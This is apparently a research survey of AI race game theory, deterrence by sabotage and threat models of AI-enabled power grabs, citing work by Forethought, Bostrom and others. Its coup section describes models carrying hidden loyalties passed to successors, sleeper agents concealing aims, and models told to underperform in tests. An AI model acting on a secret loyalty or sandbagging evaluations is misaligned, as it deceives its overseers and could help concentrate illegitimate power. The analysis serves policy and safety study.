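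They also found that information is dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions (see the last column of the table). Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the stronger AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). If the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, and in between either can happen.

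Suppose, for illustration, that both firms' profits grow by 2 per cent a month if they race and by 1 per cent if they pace themselves. Both do better by pacing together if racing would bring a constant disaster risk of more than 1 per cent a month. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead alone, especially if it can hide its progress and build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The two papers disagree because teams in the older model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers make many choices over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to fit them better. It therefore probably helps, on balance, for companies to be open about what they have built internally.

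Openness about research could have a stronger effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on research, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

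In this model, each company races harder as more companies join. But if every company published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the common limit. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would advance everyone's AI, so the company would bear all the risk it added. Real releases come late and leave some research private, so partial openness might bring in new competitors without removing their reason to compete.

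If one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule for all developers. By this reasoning, the slowdown that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for in September 2026 would achieve little unless it bound every developer at once.

### When a state would choose to pause

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that each state would gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a model in which two states each choose to pause or race. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses accepts delay in return for complete safety, and can still win.

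A state scores 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe loss, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Both states score −C in a catastrophe. The model also includes the states' capability gap and a measure of uncertainty, σ. A higher σ makes the stronger state less certain to win.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected score of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82 per cent, so its expected score is

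0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is below 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, so each state will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

Pausing is much harder to justify if the rival is racing. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but lowers the total risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and any catastrophe would then be its doing. A state would pause alone only if C were above about 8.9.

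Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". Their formulas give these ranges for C, first for equal states and then for a leader that is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale:

| World | Outcome | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
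| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Pausing sets a state back 0.15 on the same scale, so a leader ahead by 0.2 can pause and still be in front. This makes a lasting mutual pause easier to reach than it would be between equals, although at moderate values of C the follower exploits the leader's caution.

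Diffusion would narrow the gap, so the leader would give up more by being cautious. It would also reduce the winner's advantage, because the loser could soon copy the winner's technology. With equal states and W = 0.7, the two thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. The net effect of wide access is unclear here too. Roussel and colleagues expect more states to leave fewer situations in which a pause is rational.

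The 15 per cent figure is a judgement that draws on surveys of AI researchers. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as permanent loss of human control. The 15 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. At 5 per cent, the thresholds for equal states become 2.9 and 5.2. A mutual pause is then harder to keep, but a state has less reason to start racing when its rival already is.

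The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more likely, citing open letters, polls and new government institutes as signs that people see a higher C. These are good evidence of public worry, but weaker evidence of what a head of government would do after learning that a rival was six months from superintelligence.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Between equal states, the bottom of this range is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a mutual pause. The middle is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

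If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, so on these numbers even a poor system for checking compliance would be enough. But this result depends on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, a state needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back.

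According to Katzke and Futerman, the difference is large because the case for racing assumes an extremely powerful technology. If superintelligence can overwhelm every army, a state that loses control of its own superintelligence is in mortal danger. Rivals would also have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the few people who controlled the system could overthrow their own government. Failing to keep the project secret invites theft, which ends the state's lead, but preventing theft may leave rivals with no option but force.

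The paper also gives an example of how a state could accept all this and still race. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing therefore carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for restraint. To make restraint the safer choice, an agreement would have to bring the risk of China building a superintelligence below 10 per cent, so the argument depends largely on how much the two governments trust each other.

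Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing starts from that lack of trust. He believes that China is still a serious contender, that superintelligence will be decisive both economically and militarily, and that the survival of the free world depends on getting it first. Supporters add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing down AI may also slow down safety work. A large lead could also give the winner time to be careful at the end. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the winner would have such a lead. They argue that China would be least likely to attack an American project if it thought it could still win, which implies a close race.

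Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a lead would be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels and suggest that dominating a rival may take a large gap, something like level 30 against level 15. Very advanced AI could defeat a country with only today's systems and still fail against one a few months behind. The case for racing seems to assume that at some level N, AI can dominate anyone still at N − 1.

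Getting 15 levels ahead would be difficult. Rivals can steal the leader's weights, train their own models on its outputs, or sabotage it once they see it pulling ahead. An intelligence explosion might create such a lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no human actor would have the advantage. This last point is weaker than the others, because a higher chance of losing control makes a decisive advantage less likely but still possible, and a government might accept that risk.

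Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the argument into payoffs, which they offer only as a ranking:

| What the two states do | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| A state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that is correct, because racing alone now only equals mutual restraint. But if a state has any doubt that its rival will hold back, racing is still the better choice on these numbers, because it loses nothing if the rival holds back and gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on the paper's other claims, that one side's racing provokes the other and that cooperation brings extra benefits. Both are plausible, and both are about how governments react to each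 other, which a payoff table takes as given.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also make racing less attractive by threatening to disable a rival's superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival that builds a superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of the system, and may dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Other powerful states therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

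The threat escalates in steps. Spies find out what a project is doing, then insiders or hackers secretly sabotage its training runs. If that fails, rivals move to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would give some protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

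Deterrence works only if states agree on which projects are intolerable and can recognise them. Human supervision is especially hard to verify, because a data centre where people approve every step looks the same in a satellite photograph as one where nobody does. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections by AI systems that would examine code on site and report only whether the project had broken the rules. Without some check like this, a state would have to rely on spies to learn whether its rival had removed supervision, and might act on a false report.

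Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the threat as temporary at best. As methods improve, developers may no longer need huge data centres that make easy targets. A leading project could also use its own AI to find and fix security flaws, until hackers and saboteurs could do little against it. Rivals would then have only missiles left, and striking the wrong building could start a nuclear war.

Sabotage could work against a large company in much the same way as against a state. A frontier developer needs big data centres that are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. But a company could not lawfully sabotage its competitors, so the threat would have to come from governments. A foreign government that attacked an American data centre would risk a conflict with the United States. The American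 government would not need sabotage, since it could order the company to stop.

Sabotage works poorly against small groups. A group that runs stolen or downloaded weights on rented hardware has no distinctive building to attack, and may have few assets that anyone could threaten. Intelligence agencies are also more likely to miss a dangerous project as the number of projects grows. If they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting each project, and detections are independent, they have about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one project out of two, and a 92 per cent chance of missing at least one out of 50.

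Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for states, but for rogue actors they want to restrict capabilities by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into the models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this plan awkwardly requires security strong enough to keep the weights from terrorists but weak enough to let foreign states watch and sabotage the projects.

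MAIM therefore assumes exclusive access to powerful AI. A small group without much hardware is unlikely to outrun the leading states, so sabotage fails mainly against actors that pose little threat of domination. Such actors could still release an uncontrolled system, and threatening retaliation would do little to stop a group that wanted to do so.

### Making restraint believable

A leader could try to lower the stakes by convincing its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might do this to reduce the risk of a preventive attack. In the model of two states, a believable promise would reduce W for the follower, giving it less reason to race.

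They identify two obstacles. Penalties that seem large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. And even if its present leaders are sincere, they may change their minds once they have overwhelming power, or lose office to people who never made the promise.

Because of these obstacles, many of the usual signals don't work. Governments often show that they are serious by making a sacrifice up front, such as moving troops. But an aggressive state would gladly make one to appear peaceful, because it has even more to gain from delaying an attack until it is ready. To be useful, a penalty must apply only if the state breaks its word.

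One proposal is to keep a large number of American AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. There would have to be enough chips that losing them would matter to a superpower with superintelligence, and few American politicians would agree to put that many abroad. An aggressive leader might also attack the host before it could act.

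A stronger approach would make the forbidden action impossible. Developers might build AI that refuses to help threaten another country's survival, or weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably, or how to prove to a rival that there is no secret model that would comply. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo common forms of safety training. A built-in refusal would therefore restrain only people without access to the weights, and would do little in a model that anyone could download.

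More modest steps include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Patell and Guest don't think any of these would reassure a rival that was certain of a decisive American advantage. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts such an advantage is possible, or expects it to be brief, because a little reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

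This kind of reassurance covers only the leader's intentions. A government that promised never to attack could still let its AI work unsupervised, and a rival that feared losing control to that AI would be no safer.

### Where the payoffs come from

Each of these models starts from someone's view of how bad the outcomes are, and people have disagreed enormously about that. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that a more than three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. He also thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to gamble with humanity's survival. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" reversed that ranking. In Roussel and colleagues' model, someone with Compton's values would pause alone, while someone who believed the slogan might race.

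The models assume that safety slows development, and they use a convenient trade-off, such as one unit of ability lost for each unit of safety gained. None of them measures how much time a developer saves by removing supervision. If human review slowed research tenfold, even mild rivalry might be enough to make developers drop it.

The models also treat a state or company as one person with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government faces an election every four years, which can reward choices that harm the country in the longer term. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it notes that companies and smaller states may take part. It says its main result should still hold with more players, but leaves the formal analysis for later.

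Experiments offer limited evidence of how people behave. In one game, two players act as companies and choose in each round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The player with the most progress at the end wins a large prize, but unsafe choices add to a risk of losing everything. If each player had to pick one policy for the whole game, mutual safety would be stable only if constant unsafe play carried at least a 51.5 per cent risk of ruin. Mutual unsafe play would remain stable up to a risk of 92.1 per cent.

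People can change course between rounds, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were losing turned to unsafe choices. This weakens the hope that a leader's caution will make the follower more cautious. Unlike in a race for superintelligence, however, each player's unsafe choices in the game endanger only that player. Players who knew that their recklessness could ruin everyone might behave differently, and so might officials with years to decide and advisers to consult.

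Some of those advisers may be AI systems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models followed more extreme policies than people did in the same kind of race, so a government that relied on such models might make different choices than its own officials would.

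## Threat analysis: access held by a few people or by many

The race models treat each state or company as a single player. But a president, a general or a chief executive might use the state's or company's AI for private ends, and an outsider might steal a copy. The danger depends on what that person has besides the AI.

### What each kind of actor has and lacks

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes asking the same questions about every possible route to dominance, including what materials it needs and how long an actor would need to control the AI. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological one requires a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A rogue employee might control a superintelligence for a few hours, and officers staging a coup might control it for a few days. Four kinds of actor compare roughly as follows.

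| Actor | Computing power | Physical force | Legal authority | Secrecy | Likely time in control of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government of a leading state | Can buy or requisition it | Army and police, often nuclear weapons | Makes and enforces the law | Can classify a project, but many officials know of it | Years |
| Frontier company | Huge data centres | Almost none | Only over its own staff and property | Can hide what a model can do, but not its data centres | Until a government steps in |
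| Small group with copied weights | A modest rented supply | A few armed people at most | None | Good while it stays small | Until someone finds it |
| Individual insider | The employer's | None | Whatever the job confers | Good until colleagues or logs reveal the misuse | Hours for an employee, perhaps years for a chief executive |

Governments have the most ways to gain a decisive advantage. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which others could neutralise if they knew. A state can display its nuclear weapons and get its way by threat alone, but a company with a secret drone swarm can't, because the government would seize the drones as soon as it learnt of them. Private actors would therefore have to strike without warning, which makes their attempts more likely to end in violence.

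The main obstacle for a state seeking a decisive advantage is retaliation by other states. To remove it, an attacker would have to eliminate the leaders who could order a counterattack, destroy their weapons, or protect its own people so well that the counterattack no longer mattered. An attacker that tried any of these against a nuclear power and failed would face a nuclear war.

A frontier company may have the best AI in the world, but it has no army and no legal right to raise one. It could hack weapons that a government owns, which might take only hours or days if those weapons were automated. It could also build its own in robot factories, but that would probably take months or years, and the government could intervene at any point. Or it could supply the armed forces with AI that secretly obeys the company's chief executive, but it would have to keep the secret until the forces relied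 on the system.

A small group that had copied an AI's weights could run a few instances of it for years without anyone noticing. With so little hardware and no army, the group would be far more able to cause a disaster than to govern anyone.

A lone individual has the same limits, unless they can use an institution's computers, weapons or authority. Individuals who already run a government, an army or an AI company therefore have the best chance of dominating others.

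### Why rulers need other people's cooperation

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They assume that the AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power, and that it can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

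Today even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where discontent after a military coup was so widespread that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

Yet coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Davidson explains this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most back whichever side they expect to win. The plotters occupy important buildings, take over the radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody objects, soldiers start to believe the announcement and join the plotters. A tenth of the forces can win this way even if most of the others prefer the old government, because soldiers who prefer it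 can't safely find out how many others do too.

In mature democracies, soldiers expect each other to obey the constitution, so military coups are very rare. Davidson is more worried about executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. But such a leader still needs a broad coalition, whose members will want reasons for their orders and may balk at the worst ones.

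### Three ways to do without them

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could free a leader from this dependence. One is singular loyalty, in which AI workers openly obey one person. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking for military robots to follow that person's orders would sound reasonable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots' actions then help a coup that human soldiers might have refused to join. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei also warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to.

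A better rule for military AI is hard to write. If the AI deferred completely to a supreme court, the judges could stage a coup, but if it interpreted the law for itself, someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought recommends testing both the rules and the models on a very large number of strange cases before any army relies on them.

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would do the same to its successor, and so on, until an army bought a system that one of these models had designed. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. It also thought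 that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult because too many people would be involved, but automated research would no longer need those people.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or government department uses AI. If only a few people had the strongest AI, they could use it to hack, design weapons and plan a campaign against opponents with much weaker advice. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a company could run one to ten billion copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of developers, and automation to reduce the number of people at each developer who can use its best models. Executives could also hide a model's strength by telling it to do badly in tests.

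These dangers reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best research AI can give a model a secret loyalty that auditors with weaker AI cannot detect. A secretly loyal model can create exclusive access by fully helping whoever it serves and giving everyone else slightly worse advice.

A person who has to approve an AI's actions can refuse to take part in a crime, or report it. Removing that person may remove an important check, even if it speeds up the work only a little. Speed also adds to the danger. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes Hadshar's concern that existing checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and may not work against a vast and very fast AI workforce.

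Forethought's case rests mainly on reasoning and invented scenarios, and its comparison with a few battalions is one of the weaker steps. Human soldiers stay passive partly because they can't tell what the others think. Military robots could exchange messages instantly, and their designers could train them to resist an illegal takeover, so a disloyal 10 per cent might have to fight the other 90 per cent. Davidson's version, in which the other 90 per cent do nothing, is plausible if designers decide that it is safest for robots to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. They might well decide that, since a robot that takes sides could pick the wrong one.

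A successful coup would bring control of only one country. But whoever took over the country with the strongest AI would inherit its lead, and would gain a decisive strategic advantage if that lead later grew large enough.

### The case for several holders

If everyone had access to powerful AI capabilities, a small group would find it much harder to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. But some of the same capabilities would help terrorists and hostile states. Forethought therefore recommends a different degree of sharing for each capability.

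| Capability | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it | The results are dangerous in almost anyone's hands |
| Hacking | At first, people who protect critical systems; later, more users | Defenders need time to repair flaws |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors | They can search for secret loyalties |
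| Strategy | The public where possible; otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | It is widely useful, and most dangerous when only one side has it |

Forethought wants these outsiders to have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If that is too dangerous, they should at least be able to monitor how the insiders use the AI. Equal access to a model is also of little use if one side has far more hardware to run it on. For the armed forces, Forethought recommends buying AI from several developers and ensuring that no single person can command enough autonomous weapons for a coup.

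Forethought opposes merging a country's AI companies into a single national project unless other risks make that necessary. Nobody outside such a project would know enough to check its models, and a single hidden flaw could affect every system the government used. Forethought acknowledges that a merger could slow racing and make the weights harder to steal.

A determined president or chief executive could remove many of these protections. Forethought argues that the protections would still help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support them, since none can be sure that whoever takes over will be a friend. This reason seems most convincing before anyone has a clear lead, so the protections are much easier to agree on early.

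### What changes with a thousand holders

Every additional actor with access to powerful AI is another that might attempt a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 independent actors have a dangerous capability, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of attempting a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none tries in a given year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 63 per cent. If only one actor had the capability, and was 50 times as likely to try as each of the thousand, the yearly chance of an attempt would be 5 per cent, which is still far lower than 63 per cent.

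These numbers are invented, and an attempt is not a catastrophe. The next step is to include the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt | Yearly chance of a catastrophe: one holder | Yearly chance of a catastrophe: 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 63% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 39% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

An attempt would probably succeed less often with a thousand holders than with one, because the other 999 could resist with comparable AI. If the success rates were equal, a thousand holders would always be more dangerous. If a sole holder's attempts succeed half the time, the yearly risk is 2.5 per cent. With a thousand holders, the yearly risk is 1 per cent if resistance cuts the success rate to 1 per cent, but 9.5 per cent if it cuts the rate only to 10 per cent. The argument for wide access therefore depends heavily on how well slightly weaker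 AI can defend against the strongest.

The harm per success matters as well. At a 10 per cent success rate, the thousand holders cause one success every ten years on average. If each success kills a million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. A sole holder who succeeds half the time does so once every 40 years on average, which would give the same expected toll if each success killed four million. Comparing a million deaths with a dictatorship that kills few people but rules billions is harder, and readers who agree on every probability may still disagree about which is worse.

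Finally, the comparison depends on how long the harm lasts. If the world needed two years to recover from each success by one of the thousand, it would spend roughly a fifth of its time recovering. That would be awful, but people could learn from each attack and strengthen their defences. If a sole holder has a 2.5 per cent chance each year of taking over permanently, the chance of a takeover within 30 years is 53 per cent, and people would have no chance to learn from it. The comparison reverses if one of the thousand could release something that ended civilisation. With a yearly risk of 9.5 per cent, the chance of that within 30 years would be 95 per cent.

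The calculation also treats all the holders as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 999 of them would never attempt a catastrophe and the last one certainly would. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but an attempt is now certain, and excluding that one holder removes the danger. Vetting could therefore greatly reduce the risk if the danger came from a few recognisable people, but would help much less if almost anyone might attempt a catastrophe.

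Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), argues that powerful AI would put dangerous capabilities in the wrong hands. Someone who can make a deadly pathogen today is probably a highly trained scientist with a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. An AI that patiently guided anyone through the work would give the loner that skill. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Other barriers are also weak. In an MIT study Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

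Amodei thinks the best objection is that few such people would try. A biological attack could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim, and might take months of careful work, which most disturbed people lack the patience for. He replies that some terrorists do have the patience, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". This reply is strong if one attack could kill millions, but weaker for capabilities that allow only limited damage.

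### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or eliminated the materials. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, they could have destroyed hundreds. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

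The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
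- People have very varied motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a drop of more than 50 per cent in world output lasting over a decade.

The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If such a group could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. A single successful attack with the pathogen would be enough to cause devastation. If it took 100 successful nuclear attacks to do the same, and there were one a year, the world would have decades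 to respond.

For the same reason, reducing the number of people who want to destroy everything may not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving that number might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the next such weapon would be, and if one attacker is enough, halving a large group of potential attackers would still leave too many.

The world is vulnerable to easily made weapons, but also to situations in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause enormous harm, for example because whichever side strikes first will survive. A race to superintelligence could create such incentives. Limiting powerful AI to two superpowers would protect the world from terrorists using it, but not from this danger.

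Bostrom's general remedies are much stronger policing within countries and much stronger global governance. His extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. If this cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. More limited measures would give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, instead of DNA-making machines being sold to anyone. Companies that offer AI as a service and keep the weights private have a similar kind of control.

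Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He says almost nothing about his remedies' disadvantages, which he considers well known. The central one here is that a government with AI that watched everyone would be ideally equipped for the kind of takeover that Forethought fears, especially if the AI obeyed one person. Using such surveillance to protect the world from a thousand holders of powerful AI could make a sole holder almost impossible to remove.

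### The unilateralist's curse

Wide access can be dangerous even if every holder means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but some of them misjudge it. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and there are N members, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

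P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The formula is the same as in the example of 1,000 holders, but here nobody has bad motives. In the paper's main example, the action has a true value of −1, and each member's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each member therefore has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action is beneficial. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four members and 97 per cent with 20.

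Publishing the weights of a powerful model fits this pattern. If 20 developers had equally dangerous models and only the most optimistic one published its weights, that developer would still have decided for everyone. Nobody could undo the decision once people had copied the files. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

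"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when several people can each take the same action alone, each should be less willing to do so. They could discuss the evidence with the others first, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if the action's apparent value is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

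The curse also works in reverse when every member has a veto. Suppose five institutions must all approve a use of powerful AI that has a true value of +1. If each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 58 per cent of the time. With the same error rate, if any one of them could act alone, the chance that someone would carry out a harmful action with a value of −1 would also be 58 per cent. With a majority vote, the chance of either mistake is about 3 per cent. Majority voting can therefore let several parties share control of a dangerous capability without any one of them being able to use it alone or block its use.

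These figures assume that the members make independent errors. AI developers read the same research and employ people with similar training, so they may all make the same mistake. That would make one reckless outlier less likely, but it would also make a majority vote less reliable. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that history doesn't clearly support conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. A rule against acting alone would also discourage people who are right when everyone else is wrong. If an action is reversible, discouraging those people may well do more harm than good. The case for conformity is much stronger for a permanent release.

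### Concentrating or sharing access

The strongest argument for concentrating power starts from weapons that are cheap to use and very expensive to defend against. A defender has to protect everything, while an attacker can look for the weakest point or start two epidemics at once. Deterrence also becomes less reliable as more actors hold such weapons. The cost of building an AI with a given ability keeps falling, so a small company may later be able to afford a capability that only superpowers can afford today. Supporters conclude that some authority must take control while few actors have such capabilities, and must stay far enough ahead to enforce the rules. Everyone else could still use AI for medicine or business through services that refuse to help with weapons.

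Some supporters add that life under such an authority might be quite good. If AI makes production extremely cheap, rulers who care even slightly about other people could make everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves. But people who depended on that generosity could not insist on it or replace rulers who changed their minds. The argument for such an authority also shows at most that someone must control the most dangerous capabilities, which several governments or companies could do together.

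In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work with the strongest AI models, and on what. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and he thinks many leaders of AI companies are serious and thoughtful. But he argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", because the public has no say in these decisions. He also thinks openness improves safety, as it did in medicine and aviation, where many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions.

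The comparison with aviation supports openness about most research, including AI safety research, but not publishing a capability that could cause a permanent disaster, because people can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive to investigate it. Konwinski proposes a "research commons" rather than openness regardless of the risk. Scientists from many institutions would share state-of-the-art models and enough hardware to work at the frontier. This resembles Forethought's proposal to share research capabilities with independent parties, but on a much larger scale. The commons would still have less money than the biggest companies, as Konwinski acknowledges, so it could help outsiders understand the strongest AI but wouldn't give them as much power as its owners.

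Amodei, who runs one of those companies, also writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people should probably worry substantially more about larger, established actors using AI to seize power than about misuse by the public. Among these actors he includes countries that might use a lead in AI to dominate others.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what kind of sharing people have in mind. If ten vetted institutions each have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of attempting a catastrophe, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a thousand actors with the same yearly chance. Vetted institutions can use the AI through a service that keeps logs, whereas open release removes both the vetting and the logs. Anthropic also runs separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons, which Amodei says add close to 5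 per cent to the cost of running some models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such programs.

Vetting also has weaknesses. Powerful institutions may be more tempted to seize power than ordinary users. If each of the ten had the same 5 per cent yearly chance of trying as the sole holder, the chance of at least one attempt would be 40 per cent. If a sole holder's attempts would succeed half the time, the ten would be as safe only if they stopped all but about one in 20 of each other's attempts. They are more likely to manage that if they are independent, with different leaders, funding and legal duties. Ten departments that answer to the same president would offer little protection.

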